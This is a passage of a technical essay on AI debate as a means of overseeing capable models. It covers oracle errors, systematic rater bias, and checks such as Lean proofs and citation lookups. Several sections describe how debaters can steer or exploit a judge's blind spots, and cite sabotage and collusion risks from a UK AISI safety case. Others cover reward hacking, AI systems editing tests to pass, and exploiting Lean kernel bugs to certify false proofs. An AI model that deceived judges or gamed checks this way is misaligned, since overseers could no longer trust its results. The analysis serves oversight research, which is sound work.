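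For a majority vote, *K* is at most 6. If the vote would accept a claim with probability 0.9 given correct answers, that probability is 0.233 above the two-thirds threshold, so the claim still counts as true, and the debate theorem applies, as long as δ is at most 0.233/6, or about 0.039. If δ is between 0.039 and 0.094, the acceptance probability may fall between one third and two thirds, where the theorem gives no guarantee. The claim could count as false only if δ is above 0.094.

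The same calculation, which is not in the 2023 paper, gives very different margins for the contract:

| Procedure | Acceptance with correct answers | *K* | Tolerable error per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90% | 6 | 3.9 percentage points |
| Contract, 15 lawyers per clause | 93% | 13 | 2.0 percentage points |
| Contract, one lawyer per clause | 90% | 2,000 | 0.012 percentage points |

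Oracle errors do more harm if one lost run is enough to convict Alice. In the October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues, with a sensitivity limit of 4 and three rounds, a lie may be caught in only one run out of 64, so the judge needs 293 runs to be 99 percent confident of catching it. If the oracle errs independently on 2 percent of checks, an honest Alice avoids conviction across all 293 runs with probability 0.98²⁹³, or 0.27 percent. This figure is a calculation from the theorem, which itself assumes an oracle without errors.

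The judge can count losses instead. An honest Alice loses 2 percent of runs. A lying Alice who is caught as rarely as the theorem allows loses 3.5 percent:

(1/64) × 0.98 + (63/64) × 0.02 = 0.035.

In 1,300 runs, an honest Alice loses 26 on average and a lying Alice loses 45 or 46. If the judge rules against Alice when she loses 35 or more, the verdict is wrong about 5 percent of the time, whether she is honest or lying. Reducing the error rate to 1 percent takes about 2,500 runs. At ten minutes per query, a lawyer needs 217 hours for 1,300 runs, compared with 49 hours for 293 runs.

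The number of extra runs needed grows quickly with depth, because the judge has to detect an ever smaller difference between two loss rates. With five rounds, reaching 95 percent confidence takes about 3,100 runs if the oracle is perfect and about 250,000 if it is wrong 2 percent of the time.

If lawyers slip independently of one another, another remedy takes much less work. Whenever a lawyer contradicts Alice, the judge asks four more, and she loses the run only if at least two of them also contradict her. With 293 runs, this convicts an honest Alice about 1.4 percent of the time and lets a liar escape about 1.1 percent of the time. It takes only about 24 extra answers when Alice is honest. So the judge needs to count losses only if repeating a question would produce the same wrong answer.

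Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees for a related case, in which a person questions a single AI system and sometimes gets a check wrong. The person accepts a claim once it passes enough checks and rejects it if it fails one. A true claim's chance of acceptance is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chances that the system responds adequately and the person checks correctly. Adding checks therefore gives more protection against false claims but also more chances to reject a true one.

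Suppose each check would expose a false claim half the time and the person gets 2 percent of checks wrong. Seven checks let a false claim through less than 1 percent of the time, but they also reject a true one 13 percent of the time. With stronger checks, fewer are needed, so the person has fewer chances to reject a true claim by mistake. Zhang and colleagues leave the error rates to be established for each application. Their simulations used a language model in place of the person, so they don't measure how reliable people are.

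### A few flatly wrong answers

δ is the oracle's largest error on any question. If the oracle is completely wrong about even one question, δ is close to 1 and the bound *K*δ is useless because it allows any shift.

Low sensitivity makes the conclusion more robust to oracle errors. In the survey of 99 papers, of which 66 support the claim, the conclusion is wrong only if the oracle is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob's sampling weights give a similar bound for other aggregators, since errors with a total weight below 1 can't reverse the conclusion. If the claim also depends on one dataset with a weight of 1, a single error about that dataset is enough to reverse the conclusion.

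In a tree with three levels of such votes, the main conclusion can be wrong only if at least 17³ = 4,913 of the 970,299 final answers are wrong. That is 0.5 percent of them, but so few errors would make the conclusion wrong only if they fell in exactly the right places. These figures follow from the definition of sensitivity.

The protocol still rewards Alice for agreeing with the oracle on every subclaim, including those the oracle gets wrong. If the oracle wrongly rejects one of the 66 papers and Alice truthfully defends it, she loses every run that ends at that paper. She does better if she predicts the mistake and lists only the other 65. Her main conclusion remains correct, but she has learned to give a false answer about one paper.

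In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open which computations debate can verify if the oracle errs on an arbitrary set of questions of limited size, or makes arbitrary errors on a random set. They expected the oracle to be flawed in practice, partly because developers often replace people with a reward model, which learns to imitate human judgements from a limited sample.

For the ε-robust computations of Chen and colleagues, a debate gives the same verdict as it would with a perfect oracle, as long as at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

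Without robustness, debate rules alone can't solve the problem. If the oracle approves all 2,000 clauses but may be wrong about one, the contract may be sound or may contain one bad clause. The oracle's answers are the same in both cases, so a judge who relies only on them can't be right in both. The review would have to ask different questions, such as several independent ones about each clause.

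### Letting Bob overrule the oracle

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes giving Bob a limited power to reject the oracle's answers. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob chooses a classifier, a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions. If the judge asks a marked question, Bob can replace the answer with any other. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors. The post gives a less certain answer for debaters with limited computing power.

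Suppose Bob may mark 10 percent of the questions about the 99 papers. He can then overturn nine answers, which leaves Alice with 57 supporting papers, still a majority. In the contract example, marking even 1 percent of the questions lets him overturn 20 answers. He needs to overturn only one, so Alice loses however good the contract is.

These examples measure ε on the questions in the argument. If we instead measure ε over all the questions people normally answer, 99 papers on one subject are a negligible part of the total, so Bob can mark them all and Alice loses. A reader raised a similar objection about deciding whether a computer program ever stops. Bob could reject every answer relevant to one program, because those questions are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs.

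Developers could also measure ε on the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. They can observe these questions, but people may be wrong about a far larger share of them than of ordinary questions. As the post notes, debaters might concentrate on strange questions, almost all from the small fraction of ordinary questions that people get wrong.

The classifier is too large to write down, so the post adapts cross-examination. Before the debate, the developers save a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff. They ask Cliff about each question, resetting him every time, and test him on random questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many. Cliff therefore has to work out much of his strategy before he knows how the debate will go, which may be very hard.

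There is also no obvious way to find the right ε, since many of the questions have no known correct answers to compare with. A reply in the comments suggests comparing people's answers with those of larger expert teams who have more time, or raising ε until the system stops making progress and then reducing it a little. The second method would show how much error correction developers can practically use, but not how often people are wrong.

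### If most answers may be wrong

An older theorem seems to guarantee much more. In *The Noisy Oracle Problem*, Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1990) study a judge who consults an honest source with unlimited computing power over a line that an adversary can tamper with. A polynomial-time judge can still settle every problem in PSPACE even if most of the answers that arrive are false, as long as a non-negligible fraction are genuine.

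If only 1 percent of messages arrive intact, a judge who asks a question 1,000 times has a better than 99.99 percent chance of getting at least one correct answer, but it is hard to tell which answers are correct.

Feige and colleagues explain their solution using an example in which a judge consults several sources, at least one of which is honest. When two sources disagree about who can win a game from a given position, the judge has them play it out from there. The honest source has backed the side that can win and makes the best moves, so it wins. The judge discards the loser and moves on to the next disagreement.

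With a noisy line, the judge doesn't know which answers come from the same source, so a dishonest source could back the true winner and then discredit that side with bad moves. The judge therefore keeps a table of positions rather than just one. In each round, a source can pick a column and make a move in every position in that column, and these moves form a row of the next table. As long as one source plays honestly, the table always has a complete row or column in which the true winner is still winning.

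Feige and colleagues compare their model to two lawyers arguing before a judge with little time, so their "oracle" is much more like a debater than like the lawyer the judge consults about clause 212. The method works because the judge can see who won at the end of the game. If the last question is what clause 212 means and the answers conflict, the judge has no final score to check. A majority vote is enough if most answers are correct, but otherwise the judge cannot identify the correct minority. This limit on applying the theorem to human judgement is an inference from the proof.

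### Errors that raters share

Asking more people makes the majority answer less likely to be wrong because of random slips, but more likely to be wrong when most people make the same mistake. If 60 percent of lawyers misread a clause in the same way, the majority of 15 randomly chosen lawyers is wrong 79 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong 98 percent of the time.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause such systematic errors when people oversee more capable AI systems. Irving's example is that people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes, so the judges may share a bias towards approving them. This matters to AI companies, many of which plan to use this kind of oversight for automated safety research.

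This problem is central to the 2025 debate safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. Debate training is supposed to limit how often the agent gives wrong answers. A key assumption is "good human input", meaning the judgements used in training reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that arise. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to establish.

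They expect random errors to cancel out over training, so they focus on systematic ones. Developers would have to limit the gap between people's judgements and reality, and the gap between those judgements and the model that simulates them in training. They could measure the first gap by running trial debates in mathematics, but the results may not apply to subjects without known answers. The simulated judge might also deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent.

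Buhl and colleagues limit the damage by having the agent work only on AI research questions that don't involve value judgements, where they expect less bias, and in an isolated data center that the company regularly resets. They assume the worst about any remaining errors, and argue that successful sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent could get past the judge. The agent's final paper also has to pass a series of debates. Repeating the debate helps against random errors, but if every judge has the same blind spot, a flaw can pass all the debates as easily as one.

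A judge's errors also don't always average out over training. In November 2026 Lechner and colleagues studied debaters who learn from a judge's verdicts, some of which are wrong. In ordinary online learning, a system that gets 100 false labels in 10,000 rounds can keep its own mistakes close to 100, plus a smaller term. Lechner and colleagues constructed debate problems in which a learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but on the order of *dk* if the judge gets *k* rounds wrong. With *d* = 10 and 100 misjudged rounds, the learner makes on the order of 1,000 mistakes, and training for longer with the same rate of misjudgement need not improve its error rate. The result allows the wrong verdicts to fall in the worst possible places, so random errors may do less harm.

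### Answers that a debater can steer

In the formal model, the oracle's answer depends only on the text of the question. In recursive debate, Alice writes the subclaims, so she strongly influences that text. Suppose people wrongly accept 2 percent of false claims, and Alice can tell which ones. If she words every false subclaim so that it falls within this 2 percent, the oracle never contradicts her. Her chance of being caught falls from at least 1 in 64 per run to zero, so extra runs don't help. The theorem still holds, because it defines a true answer as whatever the oracle accepts.

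Training pushes debaters in this direction. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimization concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Systems that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, so another copy of the model may be no better at noticing them.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studied debates before a weaker AI judge, reports less reward hacking but predicts that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what they can do. When Alice has given a flawed derivation, learning to convince the judge of the true solution seems much harder than learning to exploit the judge's blind spots. The judge was a model and the tasks were mathematical, so people judging other subjects may have different weaknesses.

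Developers can remove some of Alice's influence by showing the rater the final question without the debate that led to it. Cross-examination also helps, because a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate can't tailor its answers to the dispute. Neither measure prevents her from choosing a misleading subclaim at the start. Developers could let Bob reword it, but then he could steer the answer too.

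## Which external checks behave like a trusted oracle?

A debater can steer a lawyer's answer by how they word the question, but they can't word a text search so that it finds a sentence that isn't there. Some subclaims can therefore be checked by a machine instead of a person. The theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat all such checks alike, but in practice they differ a lot.

The proofs require an oracle that neither debater can alter and that gives Alice, Bob and the judge the same answer, or at least the same probability of a "yes" each time. The proofs count queries but not the resources each query takes, which affect whether a debate is worth holding. The table compares five checks on these points, and its entries are inferences from the evidence that follows.

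| Check | Same answer for everyone? | Can a debater alter the answer? | Price of a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker (Lean) | Yes | Only through a bug in the checker | Under half an hour for a huge proof |
| Program test | Yes, if everyone runs the same software | Yes, with access to the test or the machine | Usually seconds |
| Database lookup | Yes, if everyone uses the same saved copy | Yes, by adding or editing entries | Seconds |
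| Quotation match | Yes, given a saved copy and a matching rule | Only by altering the source | A fraction of a second |
| Human rating | No | Yes, through the wording of the question | Minutes or hours |

### A proof checker

Lean comes closest to a trusted oracle. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code within about a day and got the same raw proof file. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that nanoda, a checker written independently of Lean's own, accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes.

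Lean can therefore handle the arguments that random checking can't. A million-step proof has a sensitivity of a million if Alice presents it as one long AND, but it takes only a single query if she presents it as a Lean file. This makes it appealing to require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep prover-estimator debate for the fuzzier ones, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest.

A debater might still tamper with the answer, because a Lean file can contain code that runs while Lean processes it. On July 22, 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug that let such code make the kernel, the core program that checks proofs, accept any statement. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the bug did not affect the recommended procedure for untrusted proofs, which uses the comparator tool.

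Six days later the developers fixed a second bug, which did get past comparator. Ramana Kumar had used it, with AI assistance, to publish a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a minimal example, according to their account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Nanoda didn't have the bug. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that one proof can exploit both a bug in the kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda, as Kumar demonstrated.

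Mathematicians seldom try to deceive Lean, but a debater trained to win would have a reason to look for bugs that let it accept a false proof. The judge should therefore run several independent checkers. The Lean and Mathlib communities did this for the Riemann proof, running the checkers on an exported file that contained no executable code. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

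### What the formal statement means

Lean certifies a formal statement, but people usually debate an informal one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." The empty set is compact by the usual definition, but a function on it has no values and so no maximum. The paper treats a Lean version as faithful if it requires the set to be nonempty and as faulty if it doesn't. Because the English doesn't state this requirement, the translator has to know what mathematicians mean by the sentence.

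In a pilot study for that paper, 19 percent of one system's translations of graduate-level statements changed the meaning in some way. Some statements have no single right translation. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) has a separate label for cases where reasonable readings of the same wording lead to different verdicts on the same Lean code.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2 percent of the translations by an agent built on GPT-5.2 as valid code, but only 57.7 percent both compiled and passed a check of meaning by two AI judges. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed this check, and confirmed 54 as real errors. Letting the agent see Lean's error messages greatly increased the share that compiled,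 but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the check of meaning, so an agent that keeps repairing its code until Lean accepts it can end up stating a different theorem.

Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. GPT-5.2 accepted 83 percent of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21 percent of its own one-shot attempts. It rejected 54 of the newer models' translations, but a review found that only four of those translations were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it was partly reviewing its own work. These translations were also honest attempts, whereas a debater could drop a hypothesis on purpose and hope the judge doesn't notice.

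The safest remedy is to settle the formal statement before anyone tries to prove it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. For new statements, *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) describes an automatic check that tests whether a translation implies a set of auxiliary theorems and whether those theorems imply the translation. The check agrees with experts in 98.8 percent of cases. Someone still has to judge whether the auxiliary theorems capture the intended meaning, but can do so before the debate, when neither debater has a side to defend.

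### A program test

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate about a large software change. Bob says a function returns the wrong value on a particular input. Alice traces the function step by step on that input, and Bob disputes one step, a call to a library function. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the production system uses a different version of the library. The judge looks up the version number and can rule without understanding the rest of the code.

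If Alice claims that the code is correct on every input, one failed test refutes her, but a passed test confirms only one case. Tests therefore help Bob more than Alice, though he still has to find an input that fails. If the code fails on one input in a million, 1,000 random tests would miss the bug 99.9 percent of the time.

Running code gives everyone the same answer only if they use the same code and libraries, and even then different chips may round numbers differently. The judge also has to control the machine and the test files, since AI systems have edited tests to make them pass.

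### A lookup and a quotation match

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how often a lookup misses a real source. The team checked 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. They first searched by title in an index built from two large research catalogs, and 95.1 percent of the references matched. Many of the rest were real sources, such as non-academic items or papers whose titles the software had misread. After an AI model removed the non-academic items and corrected titles, 1.54 percent still had no match, and the team searched for those in Google Scholar.

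"Not found" is therefore weak evidence that a reference was invented. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.39 percent of references in arXiv preprints were invented as of August 2025. At that rate, about one in thirteen of the first search's misses would be invented, and about one in four of those left after the cleanup. These ratios are rough because they combine a miss rate for all four archives in the study with an invention rate for arXiv alone.

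A debate can avoid this problem by making Alice produce the source. The source is itself a short witness that it exists, whereas Bob would have no comparable way to prove that it doesn't.

Databases are easier to alter than a proof checker. Alice could edit a page during the debate, or publish one of her own and cite it. Treating the web as an oracle, as Chen and colleagues do, assumes that its pages stay the same. A copy saved before the debate comes close to meeting this assumption because it rules out later edits. But the copy could still include a page that Alice planted earlier, so the judge also has to decide which publishers to trust.

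Once the judge has a saved copy, checking a quotation is a text search. The parties need a rule for trivial differences such as line breaks and curly quotation marks. They need a stricter rule for omissions, because otherwise Alice could cut the word "not" from the middle of a sentence. The search takes so little compute that sensitivity hardly matters. A claim that needs 99 quotations to be genuine has a ρ of 99, which is too high for a few random checks by people, but a program can check all 99.

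### A human rating

Human raters are expensive, and debaters can influence them. Raters also disagree, even on fairly technical questions. In the *Beyond Compilation* study, three reviewers judged whether Lean statements matched their textbook originals, and each pair agreed on 75.9 to 91.1 percent of cases. In one disputed case, the textbook claims that a map has two properties, but the Lean version states only one because the other is built into the type of object it uses. One reviewer accepted this and two did not.

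If each reviewer errs independently, these agreement rates correspond to error rates of roughly 5 to 14 percent per reviewer. At 14 percent, a majority vote of five reviewers would take five times the work and still be wrong about 2 percent of the time, which is often enough to affect a debate. If the reviewers share misunderstandings, the true error rates are higher than these figures.

### Five questions inside a citation

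Suppose Alice says that caffeine improves exam results. She cites a trial and quotes a sentence from its abstract. To rely on this citation, the judge needs answers to five questions:

1. Does the trial exist?
2. Does its abstract contain the quoted sentence?
3. Does the trial support Alice's claim?
4. Are its findings right?
5. Are they typical of the evidence?

AI systems have often failed on the first question when they cite from memory. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early test in which GPT-3.5 invented 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 invented 18 percent. The rate also depends on the topic. In a later test, GPT-4o invented 28 to 29 percent of its references on lesser-known mental disorders, but 6 percent on major depression. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that a 2026 benchmark of 13 models found rates from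 14 to 95 percent.

The rates in finished papers are much lower, presumably because authors find many of their own references and remove some of the invented ones. Zhao and colleagues estimate that by August 2025, 0.21 to 1.91 percent of references were invented, depending on the archive. They estimate a total of about 147,000 invented references across the four archives in 2025. They calculated this total from the rise in unmatched titles since language models came into use, so it doesn't show which references are fake.

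Whether a reference exists is not always a yes-or-no question, because it can name a real paper but give the wrong authors or year. Invented references often combine real authors with a made-up title. A lookup should therefore compare the whole entry, and the judge needs a rule for how many wrong details to allow. With such a rule, a program can settle the first question almost exactly, and a text search settles the second.

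### Does the source support the claim?

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 AI models by having them search the web and write cited reports on 130 research questions. A program extracted each cited sentence and fetched its source, and an AI judge decided whether the source supported the facts in the sentence. For the leading companies' models, at least 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent led to a relevant page, but the source supported the facts in only 39 to 77 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst.

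More searching made the citations less reliable. When the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls (searches and page visits) rose from 2 to 150, its share of supported citations fell from 79 to 17 percent. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80 to 58 percent. The links still led to relevant pages, so a judge who checked only each page's topic would have missed the decline.

These models are no longer the best available, and the method may understate how well they did. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every earlier sentence without a citation, even if it was meant only for the last one. When the AI judge is uncertain about a claim, it counts the claim as unsupported. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand.

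Whether a source supports a claim can depend on how much of the source the writer has seen. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small model that saw only an excerpt of each source. Lengthening the excerpts from 400 to 1,500 characters raised the share of supported claims from 45 to 58 percent. The amount of text probably matters for whoever checks the claim too. A rater who sees one sentence of an abstract may accept a claim that the next sentence qualifies, so the oracle query should include enough of the source to show such qualifications.

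Automatic checkers cost little to run, but they aren't yet accurate enough to serve as an oracle. Onweller and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark on which a version of GPT-3.5 trained for this task scored 80 percent on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. Current models are probably better, but 80 percent isn't enough. Suppose 77 percent of citations support their claims, and the checker correctly classifies 80 percent of the good ones and 80 percent of the bad ones. Then 46 percent of the citations it flags are good, and 7 percent of those it passes don't support their claims.

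Better models won't remove the problem entirely, because some cases have no agreed answer. If a trial found that caffeine improved scores on one test, for example, readers may reasonably disagree about whether it supports the claim that caffeine "improves exam results". Onweller and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison across 14 benchmarks, in which ambiguous human labels substantially changed the ranking of the checkers. Whether a source supports a claim should therefore be modelled with a stochastic oracle, where Alice forecasts the share of readers who would say yes.

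### Is the source right, and is it typical?

Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture would have passed the first three questions. The file existed, it contained the theorem, and the theorem was that the conjecture is false. Even Lean's own kernel accepted it for three days.

The caffeine trial has no proof to run, because whether its findings are right depends on how the researchers chose their participants, handled missing data and measured results. Each of these is a new subclaim for the debaters to argue about, and human judgement has to settle some of them. A lookup may find a retraction, but a trial can be wrong without having been retracted.

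Publication in a journal isn't a reliable substitute. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references, and 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there. Nonexistent sources are by far the easiest kind of error to check for, so if editors and reviewers miss that many, the judge shouldn't assume that they have checked the harder points.

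The fifth question, whether the trial is typical, is about the whole set of relevant trials. To answer it, the judge needs a list of those trials and a rule for which ones count. Bob can help by naming a trial that found the opposite, and a lookup can confirm that it exists. But one contrary trial shows only that the evidence isn't unanimous.

An AI system can be accurate about its sources and still leave out most of the evidence. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, the small model cited only about 40 percent of the sources a complete answer should have used. Giving it longer excerpts made its claims more accurate, but hardly changed the share of the expected evidence that it cited and reported faithfully. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers containing invented references, the real references lean towards prominent authors. AI suggestions may therefore skew which evidence people cite.

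Counting sources also assumes that they are independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent, and leave the question open. A debater can exploit all of these gaps by citing selectively, even if every quotation is accurate.

### Debates with verified quotations

Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions from QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions about long texts. The judges couldn't read the passage but were given verified quotations from it. Both studies compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and replies to the judge's questions. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human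 judges in the 2023 experiments made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

This setting removes most of the difficulties of checking a real citation, because the passage exists, a program can confirm each quotation, and the passage cannot be wrong about its own contents. The judge still has to decide whether a quotation supports an answer and whether it fairly represents the rest of the passage. A second debater helps with both by quoting what the first left out.

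*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so some of the gain seems to come from finding the evidence rather than judging it better. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller in later experiments on mathematics, coding and logic. The early results are therefore encouraging for sources too long to read, but less so for questions where the judge can see all the evidence and still can't tell who is right.

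More recent experiments have tested real-world claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9 percent, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 percent. With debate, the human judges were right 70.1 percent of the time. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 percent of the time.

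The judge also matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) adjusted for what judges believed before each debate, so that debate wasn't credited with answers they already knew. People improved, but the results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison without that adjustment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Developers who replace human raters with a cheaper model can't assume it will benefit from the same debates. Researchers would have to run the same debates with and without a citation check to find out how much it adds for either kind of judge.

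## Can citations that all check out still mislead the judge?

Suppose Alice claims that no trial of a drug found harm. She cites 37 trials, and a program confirms that each one exists and that its report contains the sentence she quotes. But there are 40 trials, and the other three found liver damage, so her claim is false even though every citation is genuine and relevant.

Random checks of her citations can't catch this, because they only detect false entries and her list has none. The judge would have to look for trials she left out. Even with a register of all 40 trials, ten random lookups would miss all three harmful ones about 41 percent of the time, and often no such register exists.

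### One counterexample is enough

"No trial found harm" is a *universal* claim, because it is about every trial. Citing trials that found no harm can't prove it unless they are all the trials there are, but citing one trial that found harm refutes it. "Some trial found harm" is an *existence* claim. Citing one such trial proves it, and refuting it requires checking every trial.

Bob can do the search that the judge can't. He names one harmful trial, and the judge settles the matter by looking up that trial alone. This is why Bob chooses the "for all" variables in the formula game.

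Bob can cite a counterexample only if he finds one, so when he cites none, how much the judge learns depends on how well he searched. Suppose the judge initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a harmful trial exists. If Bob would find it 90 percent of the time, his silence lowers that chance to about 4 percent. If he would find it only half the time, the chance falls to about 18 percent. If the company never published the trial, the judge learns nothing from his silence. The judge also learns little if Alice and Bob are copies of one model that miss the same trials, or if the flaw is too hard for any debater to find.

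Bob also needs a turn to cite what he finds. If Alice makes her claim in the last statement, he can't answer it, so the judge should ignore claims that first appear there. Claims with exceptions need extra turns. If Alice says that no trial found harm except those that journals later retracted, Bob can cite a trial that found harm, and Alice then needs another turn to cite the retraction.

### A debate in which every fact is true

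Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a formal model of debates like this, which they call *feature debates*:

1. The world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. Both debaters see every value. The judge knows only how likely each combination of values is.
2. The question asks for the value of a function *f* of these features. For example, *f* might be 1 if no trial found harm and 0 otherwise.
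3. Both debaters state an answer between 0 and 1 at the same time.
4. They take turns revealing one feature each, for *N* rounds.
5. The judge calculates the expected value of *f* given the revealed features. The debater whose answer is closer to this value wins.

The debaters never lie about a feature. The judge can test one feature per debate, so if Bob points out a lie, the judge can confirm it and penalize Alice.

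The correct answer wins if *f* depends on at most *N* features, because either debater can then reveal all of them. This guarantee fails at *N* + 1 features. For some such questions, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible in the worst case, and for others it is off by one half on average.

Kovařík and Carey call one kind of difficult question "unfair". For example, suppose ten trials tested a drug and none found harm. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked whether all ten trials found no harm, with 1 meaning yes and 0 meaning no, and each has three turns. The judge initially thinks each trial was equally likely to find harm or not. Alice correctly answers 1 and reveals three harmless trials. Bob answers 0 and reveals three true but irrelevant facts, such as the color of the tablets. The judge still doesn't know the results of seven trials, so the judge puts the probability that none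 of the ten found harm at (1/2)⁷, or 0.8 percent. Bob's false answer is closer to that estimate, so he wins even though all six revealed facts are true.

Here the judge rejects a true universal claim, while the danger in the opening example was accepting a false one. If one of the ten trials had found harm, Bob would have revealed it and deserved to win. The outcome also depends on the judge's initial beliefs. If the judge had thought each trial 99 percent likely to be harmless, the claim's final probability would have been 93 percent and Alice would have won.

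A more suspicious judge would have noticed that Bob knew all ten results but spent his turns on tablet colors. The judge in the feature model can't reason this way, because the model assumes the judge ignores that debaters choose what to reveal. The rules of the formula game have the same effect as a suspicious judge, since Bob loses unless he produces a counterexample. So the example is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on Bob when Alice makes a universal claim.

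That rule doesn't help when both sides have real evidence. Kovařík and Carey also study *independent evidence*, where each fact multiplies the odds of an answer by a fixed amount. Suppose 20 trials each double the odds that a drug is safe, and three each divide them by four. Starting from even odds, the full evidence favors safety by 16,384 to 1. But with three turns each, Alice multiplies the odds by eight and Bob divides them by 64, so the judge ends up with odds of 8 to 1 that the drug is harmful. Bob has no evidence left after his third turn, so with more turns Alice would take the lead on her seventh.

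The judge can at least see that this verdict is uncertain. Each debater does best by revealing its strongest evidence first, so none of its later facts can be stronger than the last one it revealed. A judge who knows there are 23 trials can work out that the 17 unrevealed ones might reverse the result.

A dishonest debater can also use true facts to waste the other's turns. Suppose Bob cites a notice that a regulator suspended one of the trials. Alice then has to use a turn to cite a second notice showing that a clerical error caused the suspension. In the worst case, she needs several facts to answer one of his.

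Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for such problems by holding the debate again with the speaking order reversed. If the judge's final belief is 30 percent in one order and 70 percent in the other, at least one answer that is optimal for the debaters is off by 20 percentage points or more. The test can't detect every failure. In the example with 20 weak trials and three strong ones, the order makes no difference and the verdict is wrong both times.

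The debaters don't always have to reveal everything to keep the error small. If each feature is half as important as the one before, and each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature, the error after *N* rounds is at most *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋. Here *L* limits how much the answer can vary, and ⌊√*N*⌋ is the square root of *N* rounded down. With *L* = 1, the error after 25 rounds is at most about three percentage points.

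### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The feature model is inspired by a 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize digits from four or six randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one had to name the correct digit while the other had to name a wrong one. They then took turns revealing pixels, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better. The debaters couldn't fake a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones.

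| Judge's accuracy | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar can switch digits | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar commits to one digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The bottom row is not directly comparable with the top one. With random pixels, the judge chooses among ten digits, but once both debaters have committed, it chooses between only two. This advantage is partly offset because an image counts as a loss for the honest debater if any of the nine possible lies succeeds. The middle row is a fairer comparison, since the judge again chooses among ten digits and any wrong choice counts as a win for the liar. With six pixels, debate still adds 15 percentage points, about half the full gain.

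The lies that succeeded were mostly false claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, the liar could often pass off a 5 as an 8. The honest debater could see blank pixels where an 8 would have ink, and revealing one would have refuted the lie, but the rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels with ink. Irving and colleagues think this restriction probably explains the pattern.

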